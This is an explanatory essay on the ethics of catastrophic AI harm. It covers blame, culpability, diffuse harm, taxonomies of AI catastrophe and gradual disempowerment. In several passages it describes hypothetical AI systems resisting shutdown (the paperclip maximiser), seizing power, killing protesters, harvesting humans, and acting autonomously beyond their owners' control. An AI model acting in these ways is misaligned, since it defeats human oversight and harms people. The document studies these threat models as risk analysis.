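# Moral frameworks for catastrophic AI harm, including diffuse harm and harm without a clear agent

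## Kinds of AI catastrophe and the moral terms for judging them

The ethics of catastrophic AI harm deals with harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, such as mass death or the lasting loss of human control over governments and economies. Writers set the threshold differently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order as examples, while other writers consider only the death of nearly everyone. The familiar moral terms for mass death, from murder to genocide, describe the acts of people who decide to kill. AI could cause a disaster through such a decision, but it could also do so through accident, carelessness or the combined effect of many ordinary decisions. In those cases it is much less clear who has done wrong, or whether anyone has.

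Two invented cases illustrate the difficulty. In the pathogen case, a small group that wants most people dead uses AI to design a virus and plan its release, and a billion people die. In the starvation case, nobody wants anyone dead. Thousands of firms and public agencies adopt AI, each because it does some job better or more cheaply. Wages disappear, land and energy once used for farming go to machines, and over some years a billion people who can no longer buy or grow food starve to death.

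The death toll is the same in both cases, so on that measure the outcomes are equally bad. This judgement is about the state of the world and does not require a culprit, since an asteroid could also kill a billion people. Saying that someone acted wrongly is a further claim about what a person or an organisation did, and saying that someone deserves blame is another, about what others may fairly hold against them. All three judgements are easy to make together in the pathogen case, which is perhaps why people tend to conflate them. In the starvation case, only the judgement about the outcome is easy.

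An act can be wrong without anyone deserving blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. John hurt her for no good reason, so the act was objectively wrong. But if he thought the button was a light switch, and had no reason to think otherwise, few people would blame him. Some philosophers, including Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael Zimmerman, think a person can also deserve blame for an act that isn't wrong, because blame depends on whether the person believes they are doing wrong. On that view, someone who releases a harmless virus, convinced that it is deadly, deserves blame.

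Some philosophers deny that an excused act can still be wrong. Kelly (2012), in *What Is an Excuse?*, attributes to P. F. Strawson and R. Jay Wallace the view that a good excuse ("she didn't mean it") shows that the agent bore no ill will, so the wrongdoing was only apparent. Kelly disagrees, citing people who act intentionally and for reasons open to moral criticism, yet deserve reduced blame or none, such as a soldier who shoots a civilian on a superior's orders or a mistreated child who bullies another child. Kelly holds that an act is wrong when nobody could justify acts of that kind to the people they hurt. How much to blame the wrongdoer, if at all, is a separate question about what is fair to them.

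This matters in the starvation case. If every participant has a decent excuse, then nobody wronged the dead on the view that Kelly attributes to Strawson and Wallace, while Kelly's own view leaves room to say that somebody did. Her examples apply here only in part, though. The soldier knows that he is shooting a civilian, but a firm that buys accounting software knows nothing comparable and seems more like John with his light switch. Anyone who claims that the firm acted wrongly still has to show that adopting AI on those terms could not be justified to the people who later starved.

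### What blame requires

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, control and knowledge. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) spell these out for AI incidents in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. The actor must have been a cause of the event, must have had a practical choice not to be one (no duress, for instance), and must have been reasonably able to foresee the consequences. They add that others may rightly blame the actor only if the actor also fell short of a moral duty or of an expected standard of care and respect. The causal requirement is easy to meet, because an actor need only be a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Many of the firms in the starvation case would probably meet it, so showing that a firm helped to cause the famine does little to settle whether it is to blame.

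Knowledge is the harder condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides it into awareness of what one is doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and the alternatives. In the starvation case, a manager who replaces a logistics team with software knows that she is buying software, but she may not know that she is helping to build an economy with no place for people. If competitors are automating too, she may believe that her only alternative is bankruptcy. Philosophers disagree about how specifically she must foresee the consequences. Some require a belief that this kind of harm might follow, in her case famine, while others require only a belief that someone might come to harm. The looser standard covers far more of the people who build and buy AI, since many of them do expect it to hurt somebody.

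Ignorance does not always excuse people, because they can be to blame for being ignorant. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act or omission that leaves a person without the relevant knowledge a "benighting act"; John's throwing away the gym's instruction booklet unread would be one. Zimmerman argues that John is to blame for this only if he was fully aware at the time that it was wrong and would leave him ignorant of something important. Otherwise, any blame must come from a still earlier act. Few wrongdoers have knowingly made such a choice, so the argument may excuse most people who do harm in ignorance, and it would excuse almost everyone in the starvation case. But a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food seems blameworthy, and Zimmerman's opponents conclude that knowledge a person has but fails to call to mind is often enough for blame.

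### From intention to negligence

Criminal law grades an agent's state of mind more finely. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a 1962 template for American criminal statutes, distinguishes four states, listed here from most to least culpable.

A person causes a result *purposely* when bringing it about is their "conscious object". The group in the pathogen case kills purposely.

A person causes a result *knowingly* when they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. Suppose an official turns a region's last farmland over to solar panels for data centres, aware that its residents will starve. The official causes their deaths knowingly, but does not aim at those deaths and would be relieved if the residents survived.

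*Recklessness* means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Critch and Russell (2023) give a fictional example in *TASRA*, their taxonomy of AI risks to society. A company's automated testing system finds that the company can gain users by getting existing users to create problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. Employees warn that nobody is checking whether the product benefits its users, but it never seems convenient to change a profitable strategy, and the company keeps expanding.

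A person shows *negligence* when they fail to notice a risk of the same kind that they should have noticed. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Porter and colleagues judge that the safety driver behind the wheel was negligent, but they object that the driver alone bore criminal liability even though the engineering failures were well documented.

Honest error is less culpable than negligence, but the two can be hard to tell apart. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, developers test a chatbot that gives advice about stress. Over six months, its users almost never regret talking to it. After the release, more than half of young adults use it. Whole groups of friends receive the same suggestion to get some distance from their stressors, and they leave jobs and schools together. The developers had never tested the bot on groups of friends. Whether that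 was negligent depends on what a reasonable developer would have thought to test, and with a new technology there may be no settled answer.

The Code's scale is cumulative, so proof of purpose also satisfies any requirement of knowledge, recklessness or negligence. The absence of intent therefore rules out only purpose, and people may still have known a catastrophe was coming, or suspected it and carried on. Legal guilt and moral blame can still differ. Kelly stresses that a person can be guilty of a crime but have a moral excuse that the law does not recognise, and anyone persuaded by Zimmerman will doubt that negligent people deserve blame unless they knowingly let themselves become careless.

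### Diffuse harm and non-agential harm

Two more terms describe how a harm comes about. Diffuse harm arises from many contributions, each small or harmless on its own. Non-agential harm is harm that nobody can trace to the choice of an agent who could be held responsible.

Jamieson (2006), in *The Moral and Political Challenges of Climate Change*, shows how a harm becomes diffuse by altering a bicycle theft. In the first version, Jack deliberately steals Jill's bike, so one identifiable person intentionally harms another who is close by in time and space. In the second, a group of strangers, acting independently, each take one part of the bike. In another, Jack and Jill live on different continents, and Jill loses her bike through a chain of events that began when Jack ordered a used one from a shop. In the last, Jack lives centuries before Jill and uses up materials that bicycle makers will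 need. Each change makes the case look less like a standard moral problem. When all the changes are combined, many people who don't know each other set off events that prevent many future people in another part of the world from ever having bikes, and it is hard to identify the agents, the victims or the causal link between them. Jamieson suggests that this explains why climate change fails to strike people as an urgent moral matter. The starvation case has a similar structure.

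But the strangers who strip Jill's bike are all thieves. Each took a part that belonged to someone else and presumably knew it. The harm they cause is diffuse, yet each of them is to blame. In an AI version of the case, a hundred companies each overrule their own safety staff and release a system that makes the power grid slightly less stable, until the grid fails. Every company was reckless, even though no single release would have brought the grid down.

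The reverse can also happen, when a single system causes a single disaster and nobody is to blame. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a hypothetical maker of an AI agent that attacks computer systems to find their weaknesses. The maker builds in the best available safeguards to keep the agent away from systems it is not meant to attack. If the agent does damage anyway, the maker is still one of the causes, but the case for blaming the maker is weak. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends this reasoning to crimes. Neither the developer nor the user who instructed the agent can predict what it will do, and the law does not treat the agent as a person, so it may commit a crime for which no one is responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. But a developer who could not have predicted this particular crime may well have foreseen that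 the system would do something of the sort, and on the looser view of foresight that is enough for blame.

Harm can also come from an AI agent whose owner nobody can find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes AI systems that trade shares without human confirmation, through bank accounts they control, and that might keep running for a long time with no identifiable owner. Somebody presumably started such a system, and that person may deserve a lot of blame even if no court ever identifies them.

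"Unintended" and "diffuse" are separate properties. Chin rates six kinds of catastrophic AI risk on several independent scales, including intent and whether the harm comes from a single agent or the interaction of many. In these ratings, gradual loss of control is unintended and results from many agents interacting. Sudden loss of control, in which one very capable system takes over, has a single agent and "variable" intent, since the system need only be competent enough to carry out plans that end in disaster. In Critch and Russell's account, the stock market's 2010 "flash crash" was both unintended and diffuse, because trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped roughly a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, with no one in particular primarily responsible. Chin adds that one very large sell order set the algorithms off, so even a diffuse harm can have an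 obvious first cause.

### Sorting catastrophes by intent

The most direct attempt to sort AI catastrophes by who meant them comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider only omnicide, by which they mean the killing of all or almost all humans, whether or not anyone intended it. Their decision tree first asks whether an intent to kill lies behind the event. If the answer is no, the omnicide is unintentional; their illustration is a longer version of the starvation case. If the answer is yes, the tree asks where the intent sits, and a short story illustrates each possibility:

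- In states: governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line, and the counterattacks escalate into a world war.
- In institutions: a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen, keeping back a vaccine for its staff and as a bargaining chip.
- In individuals: small groups who want humanity dead rehearse the attack in simulated worlds until it works.
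- In the AI itself: AI systems that already rule the world no longer need people to run the economy, and harvest them along with the rest of the biosphere as building material and fuel.

Some events would fit more than one category, so Critch and Tsimerman assign each event to the first category it matches in this order: unintentional, states, institutions, individuals, AI. If a government and its military AI both intend to kill, the event counts as omnicide by a state. The order is a sorting convention and does not imply that the government is more to blame than anyone further down the list.

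Applying the rule takes judgment, because someone has to decide which intentions lie behind an event. In the unintentional story, machines kill violent human protesters "as pests", but most of the deaths come from hunger and other side effects of the machine economy, so the authors evidently do not count the killing of protesters as the source of the omnicide. In the story about AI intent, a war between human factions kills a large part of humanity before the machines dispose of the rest. A strict reader could place either story in a different branch.

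The tree's first question draws a coarse moral distinction. An intent to kill some people is enough to make the whole omnicide intentional, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. The war between drone fleets therefore counts as intentional, although no leader wanted humanity to die out. The unintentional branch covers everything below purpose on the criminal law's scale of culpability. In Critch and Tsimerman's own unintentional scenario, many people accept the deadly side effects as inevitable, and someone who goes ahead with something they expect to kill acts knowingly or at least recklessly. The branch also includes honest error. Classifying an event as unintentional therefore means that nobody meant to kill, but it leaves open whether anybody acted wrongly.

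Critch's earlier taxonomy with the computer scientist Stuart Russell preserves more of those distinctions. It covers harm to society in general, lethal or otherwise, and sorts it into six types by whether the technology's creators formed a unified group, what they expected, and what they intended. The last column below matches each type to the states of mind described above, which Critch and Russell do not do themselves.

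| Type | When it applies | Likely state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group created the technology | Differs from one contributor to the next |
| 2. Bigger than expected | The creators expected no major impact | Negligence or honest error |
| 3. Worse than expected | The creators expected a major impact but no substantial risk | Negligence or honest error |
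| 4. Wilful indifference | The creators anticipated harm without intending it | Knowledge or recklessness |
| 5. Criminal weaponization | Creators outside government intended harm | Purpose |
| 6. State weaponization | Creators acting for a state intended harm | Purpose |

The two schemes can classify the same event differently because one considers anyone's intent, while the other focuses mainly on creators. Suppose a terrorist takes a harmless research prototype and kills with it. Critch and Tsimerman would classify this as intentional killing by an individual. Critch and Russell list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under Type 2, although they also discuss criminals who convert delivery drones to carry explosives under Type 5. Type 2 is a reasonable category for what the prototype's builders did, but it doesn't fit the terrorist's actions well.

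Critch and Russell's taxonomy also has no branch for intent in the AI itself. The later taxonomy adds one, but identifying an AI's intention does not necessarily identify anyone to blame. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot be morally responsible, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) ascribe agency to AI in the narrow sense of pursuing goals over long periods with little instruction or human mediation, but insist that this shifts no responsibility away from the humans who build and deploy it. If they are right, judging an omnicide that the AI intended still requires asking what the developers knew or ought to have known. If the developers were also blameless, the harm would be non-agential in the sense defined above, even though the AI intended it.

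Critch and Tsimerman's scheme covers only harms that kill people, so it excludes a world in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost control of their governments. Critch and Russell do include harms that kill nobody. In one of their stories, an email assistant slowly teaches a large part of the population to distrust one another, and in another, an algorithm shuts innocent people out of work. Neither taxonomy ranks outcomes by how bad they are or has a category for the regulators, customers and voters who could have stopped a catastrophe and let it happen. Both sets of stories omit extinction through falling birth rates. Critch and Tsimerman exclude it deliberately because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is "a conceptual or moral failing".

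## How a catastrophe could build up from ordinary choices

The starvation case assumes that a long run of sensible purchases could end in mass death. Several writers have tried to explain how something like that might happen. They differ over what would cause the harm, and some of their scenarios involve much more malice than others.

### One blow or many small ones

Most writing about AI catastrophe describes what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a *decisive* catastrophe, in which one abrupt event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It kills everyone, partly to stop them switching it off and partly to use their bodies as material. In Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually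 weaken society's ability to recover, until a fairly modest trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and basic income schemes have fallen short, partly because companies resist the taxes that would pay for them. Homes are full of connected appliances that criminals can hack, governments watch their citizens closely, and fabricated news has left people unsure what to believe. A coordinated cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments busy with their own emergencies fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

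Most of the people who made this world fragile had ordinary reasons. Households bought appliances for convenience, firms automated to save money, and officials presumably thought surveillance would keep people safe. Criminals and propagandists also contributed, and somebody organised the cyberattack, so the scenario does have culprits. But perhaps nobody planned the outcome, since the attackers could have wanted a blackout without wanting the end of civilisation. The damage becomes hard to reverse once society is too weak to correct itself, which could be years before the attack. Kasirzadeh does not try to say where that threshold lies.

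An obvious objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without destroying humanity's future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local shock can spread, but most of what it disrupted came back, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

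### Harms that make one another worse

Small disruptions would have to compound to do this much damage. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks that idea into three claims. First, AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and lower wages. Second, these harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Third, the total damage will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. The paper starts from fairly mild assumptions, namely that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds anything like the paperclip maximiser.

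The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Bales defends by arguing that some harms damage society's capacity to deal with the rest. Rising inequality makes more people compete for a place in the elite, and those who fail may try to overthrow it, with support from others who have lost out. Responding to one emergency uses up the staff and money needed for the next, as happened in British hospitals during Covid. Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms (if an accident shuts the public hospital, they go to a private one), so the people with the most power to act have the least reason to. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong.

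A power company might install a cheaper AI system even though it makes more mistakes than the staff, especially if other people bear the harm from accidents. Firms and governments hand over decisions to AI because they would otherwise lose to competitors that do. Bales describes three ways this situation could become permanent. A few people or states could gain enough power to hold on to it. Control could pass to many AI systems that compete for narrow interests or pursue crude targets such as GDP, while people lose the skills to work out what is going wrong. Or an AI system could seize power from a society too divided to stop it.

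Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales grants that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other accidents, but sets such cases aside to study how things could go badly wrong. This is reasonable, just as it is for NASA to study how a mission might fail. But the model then shows how the whole could be worse than the sum of its parts without showing that this is likely.

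### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future even if no harm is dramatic enough to cause alarm and every AI system does what its owner asks. Their argument starts with why institutions serve people, however imperfectly. Institutions do so partly because people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people.

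In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Employers pay people because they need their work, and that pay gives businesses a reason to serve them as customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology can't survive without living believers, which limits how much it can harm them. People easily overlook this dependence on human beings because nobody has seen a society without it. Capable AI could remove this dependence through a series of decisions that are each reasonable.

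| System | Who adopts AI, and why | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Firms, because automated rivals decide faster and can copy an AI worker for the price of computing power | Wages, the power to strike, and the spending that makes them worth producing for |
| Culture | Individuals, because AI offers patient company, tutoring and entertainment made to their taste | The protection that comes from ideas needing human hosts |
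| State | Governments, because rival states are automating and AI officials are cheaper and more obedient | Their leverage as taxpayers, officials and soldiers |

These systems may not keep each other in check. The state can regulate firms and public opinion can restrain the state, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that influence also works in the other direction. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both law and public attitudes. Solving one problem can also create a new weakness. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it solves the immediate problem of poverty, but people then rely for their income on a state that no longer needs them.

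The result could be *relative* disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than before, while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. It could also be *absolute* disempowerment, in which they cannot meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues leave where the tipping point lies as a research question, but their argument suggests that it comes roughly when a state can fund and police itself without its people, because they then lose their last leverage. They might still hold elections after that, but they would have nothing to withhold if the government ignored the result.

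The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or other rents and so depends less on its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this parallel to argue that governments should tax AI now, while they still have an incentive to look after their people. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is overstated. Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in government. This fits relative disempowerment rather well, but it also suggests that a state can keep providing for its people when it no longer needs them.

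### How the farms disappear

In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of unintentional omnicide, the process ends in human extinction. It begins in 2026, when companies adopt language models for their correspondence and customers come to prefer talking to the models. From 2027, professionals buy humanoid robots because they struggle to keep up without them. Many owners think of their robots as friends, and the robots argue fervently that they are sentient. More and more countries grant the robots legal rights, and some ban owning the most intelligent ones as a form of slavery. Politicians promise to rubber-stamp the advice of AI systems, which are better at the job, and some countries later let AI systems run for office.

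In 2030, fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do almost all valuable work, and humans become a minority of both consumers and voters. Landowners find that solar panels and machinery earn more than crops, so they stop farming. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining humans are dead.

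Each of these choices has a decent reason behind it. Granting rights to robots has perhaps the best, since it comes from concern for beings that might suffer. Yet it is also the choice that makes the disaster hard to reverse. Humans can pass a law to protect farmland only while they are a majority of voters, and machines outnumber them at the polls before anyone goes hungry.

The story's route to a large famine is easier to believe than its last step, from famine to extinction, which needs more support than the story gives it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that extinction must be argued for separately, because people live in many places and some may adapt even to a global disaster. Hungry people would try to grow their own food. For all of them to fail, machines would have to control nearly all usable land and defend it by force, and the story only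 briefly covers the decisions that would allow this.

### Would people really let this happen?

The most developed sociological criticism of gradual scenarios is *Why do we need social singularity?* by Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička accuses both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. of treating technology as the driver of history and the public as onlookers. Jedlička also argues that their scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere.

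Jedlička's counterexamples include the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's resistance includes hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and strikes over AI in the creative industries. The workers whose jobs are at risk are now often skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively. The European Union's employment protections and welfare systems may absorb shocks that would cause unrest elsewhere. People may even react before the technology arrives. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect or stop its development.

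Jedlička's charge of passivity is partly unfair. People protest in Critch and Tsimerman's account, and in Kasirzadeh's they resist surveillance and riot. Her diagram of an accumulative catastrophe also allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss uprisings at some length, and argue that a state with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could suppress them. The charge is partly right, though, because resistance in all these accounts either fails or makes the crisis worse, and its failure is explained much less fully than people's adoption of AI.

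The historical evidence for Jedlička's view is also inconclusive. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Strikes have a better record, but they work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. Both sides could therefore be right if resistance works while institutions still need people but not afterwards.

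Much depends on whether resistance comes early and whether it can survive competition. Kulveit and colleagues fear that countries which hold back will fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in the places where people have the least power. If so, Europe's caution might only delay the outcome. But this assumes that rivals cannot make and keep an agreement. Whether they can is a political question, and knowing what AI can do is not enough to answer it.

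Jedlička does not claim to have ruled out gradual disempowerment. Some paths may still lead there, and a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. The critique is best read as a demand that proponents supply the missing steps in their argument, and it should lower confidence in any scenario that unfolds without setbacks. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar demand using risk analysis. They argue that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who claims that delegation would lead to permanent disempowerment has to explain how each of these would disappear.

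Other work from 2026 tries to fill some of the gaps:

- *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, proposes an earlier stage. Before AI replaces people outright, people with AI assistants will outcompete people without them. If the assistants distort the values that their users express, important work could drift away from human values while humans are still nominally doing it.
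- *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) explains how the alternatives to AI could disappear. An organisation that replaces its junior staff saves money at once, but it stops training the people who would have become its experts.
- Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes a similar decline in government. Once institutions chase whatever problem is most conspicuous, human deliberation looks like a costly delay. Officials delegate more, lose practice, and eventually lack the expertise to challenge the AI's decisions.
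- *Memetic Capture* (2026) makes culture the starting point, because people form there the values with which they govern everything else. It cites social media algorithms, which it holds responsible for radicalising politics and shifting elections. Bales reads the evidence on a neighbouring question more cautiously, judging that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results so far.

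These proposals make the gradual scenarios more specific and so easier to test. For example, researchers could track whether firms still train junior staff, or how often officials overrule an AI recommendation. For now, the proposals explain how people could lose the ability to reverse course, but offer much less evidence that this is already happening on a large scale.

### Features that matter for moral judgement

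Investigators of the pathogen case would look for a plotter. Chin avoids the usual security term "threat modelling" for AI risks because it implies a threat actor, and a gradual catastrophe may not have one. Kasirzadeh's scenario does have one, but the plot may be far smaller than the disaster. Anyone judging the disaster morally then has to consider thousands of choices made for decent reasons, and it is hard to say whether such small contributions can be wrong at all.

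There may also be no clear moment of harm. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, thinks of an existential catastrophe as the decisive moment in human history, "the point where we failed". Gradual disempowerment might have no such point, or one that only historians could identify. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation, so people would have the least to complain about when they could most easily change course. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where human control could decline so subtly that nobody notices until commanders have given up their authority. Such gradual change makes it difficult to say who knew what, and when. If people remain comfortable throughout, what they have lost is also open to dispute.

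Many contributors are also victims. An accountant who uses AI to keep her job helps to make accountants unnecessary, and a farmer who sells his land for solar panels reduces the food supply he depends on. But the two groups only partly overlap, so the harm is not purely self-inflicted and can be unjust as well as sad. Children inherit the result without having contributed to it. Bales expects wealthy people to escape many of the harms, and notes that poorer countries may suffer most from automation because they rely so heavily on demand for their labour.

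Finally, an AI company can read several detailed descriptions of how its industry might ruin the world, whereas nobody warned John, in the earlier example, that his light switch would start a treadmill. Complete ignorance is therefore a poor excuse for the company, though perhaps still a good one for a small firm buying accounting software. But the warnings do not identify the purchase or product that will do the damage, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A company that holds back alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. It could still support rules that bind its rivals too, and if it knows of the danger and lobbies against such rules, it cannot blame competition for that choice.

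## What makes a catastrophe bad when nobody meant it

A billion people die in both the pathogen case and the starvation case, and so far the two outcomes have counted as equally bad. Being murdered may be a worse fate than dying by accident, but apparently only slightly worse. Suppose a lifeboat crew can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, one who was pushed in and one who slipped. Few people would say that the crew must save the one who was pushed, and hardly anyone would have it save one person who was pushed instead of two who slipped. People judge a killer far more harshly for malice, but they are judging the act rather than how bad the death is.

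The cause of a catastrophe can still affect how bad it is, because it affects how much people suffer. Starving over several years is probably worse than dying of a fast virus. Philosophers disagree about what else makes a catastrophe bad if nobody survives.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes *going extinct* from *being extinct*, as one might distinguish dying from being dead. Almost everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it hurt people or cut their lives short. Torres sorts views about being extinct into three positions.

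On an *equivalence view*, which Torres broadly shares, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. Extinction is then just the catastrophe with the highest possible death toll, and we can describe everything bad about it in the ordinary terms of suffering and death.

People who hold a *further-loss view* think being extinct is bad in its own right, because of what would otherwise have existed. For a total utilitarian, who wants the world to contain as much well-being as possible, the loss is the happiness of everyone who would never be born. Others regret the end of art and science, or of projects that take many generations. The German philosopher Günther Anders thought the dead would die a second time if nobody remained to remember them.

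*Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to carry on. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. He concludes that an empty world has an advantage over this one and no corresponding drawback. Other pro-extinctionists care more about the damage humans do to other species.

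Here are three ways humanity could end. In the first, an AI hunts people down over several months. In the second, it kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. In the third, people everywhere freely decide not to have children, and the last person dies of old age about 120 years later.

| Position | Violent killing by an AI | Painless sudden death | Voluntary end to births |
|---|---|---|---|
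| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Bad if death harms the person who dies | Not bad, if the choice is free and the last people live well |
| Further-loss | Terrible for the same reasons, and also for the loss of the future | Nearly as bad as the violent case, if the future matters most | Still very bad, though it cuts no life short |
| Pro-extinctionist | A terrible process with a better state at the end | Usually wrong as a method, with a better state at the end | The best way for humanity to end |

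How an equivalence theorist judges the painless case depends on whether they think death harms the person who dies. Epicurus argued that it cannot, because by then there is nobody to harm. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him has to say that there is nothing bad about instantly killing eight billion people, and most readers will take this as a reason to disagree with Epicurus. An equivalence theorist who thinks that death harms people by depriving them of the rest of their lives can call the event a horror and still deny that the empty world afterwards makes it any worse.

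The voluntary case divides even utilitarians. Jan Narveson thought morality concerns the happiness of people who exist or will exist and gives nobody a duty to create more of them, so he saw nothing wrong with a free decision to stop having children. Henry Sidgwick, who cared about total happiness, regarded a universal refusal to have children as about the worst crime imaginable. In practice, a voluntary end would be less gentle than the example suggests, because the last generation would grow old with no younger people to nurse them and would know that nothing they cared about would outlast them. Torres points out that people in ordinary disasters can at least tell one another that it isn't the end of the world. An equivalence theorist could therefore object to the third case, but only for the sake of the people living through it.

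Most pro-extinctionists forbid killing, and Benatar accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe environmental group that has called for exterminating humanity by disease. But whatever these writers think of the killer, nothing in the table depends on whether anyone meant to kill. An AI that wiped out humanity through a programming error would cause the same deaths and leave the same empty world as one built to do so.

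### Parfit's comparison, and what the public thinks

Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for a further-loss view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more. If only deaths count, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. Parfit thought the second step was much worse, because the survivors of the smaller war could rebuild, and civilisation might have most of its history ahead of it.

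The argument needs the survivors to be capable of recovering. If 80 million scattered people would die out anyway, the 99% war is just a slower extinction, and the last step matters much less. It also needs the lost future to count for something, which an equivalence theorist denies. (Some of Parfit's successors multiply the number of possible future people by small changes in the chance of survival, which raises separate problems about risk.)

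Parfit predicted that most people would disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) with a slightly altered version of his comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted the second answer as judging extinction "uniquely bad".

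The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They gave 196 Oxford students only the plain and utopian versions.

| Version | British | American | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | |
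| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long, utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit was right about the public. Agreement with his own view was more common among 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who answered the second question in the plain version, 86% judged extinction uniquely bad.

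Schubert and colleagues explain the public's answers partly by sympathy for the victims. When the catastrophe happens to zebras, or sterilises people without killing them, the immediate harm distracts participants less and more of them think about what comes afterwards. The sterilisation result is closest to Torres's distinction, because humanity still goes extinct but without most of the deaths. It is also the weakest result, because its difference from the plain version was not statistically significant in the American sample.

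The researchers also suggest that people might agree with Parfit if they reflected more, and participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with him. But the reminder directs people's attention to a particular consideration, and the utopian version nearly builds in Parfit's conclusion by making recovery certain and the future perfect. Perhaps the more surprising result is that about a quarter of British participants still disagreed with him. The second question was only put to participants who gave the expected ranking, which excluded 17% of the British participants in the plain version and 34% of the students. Some of them may have misread the instructions, but pro-extinctionists would also have been excluded.

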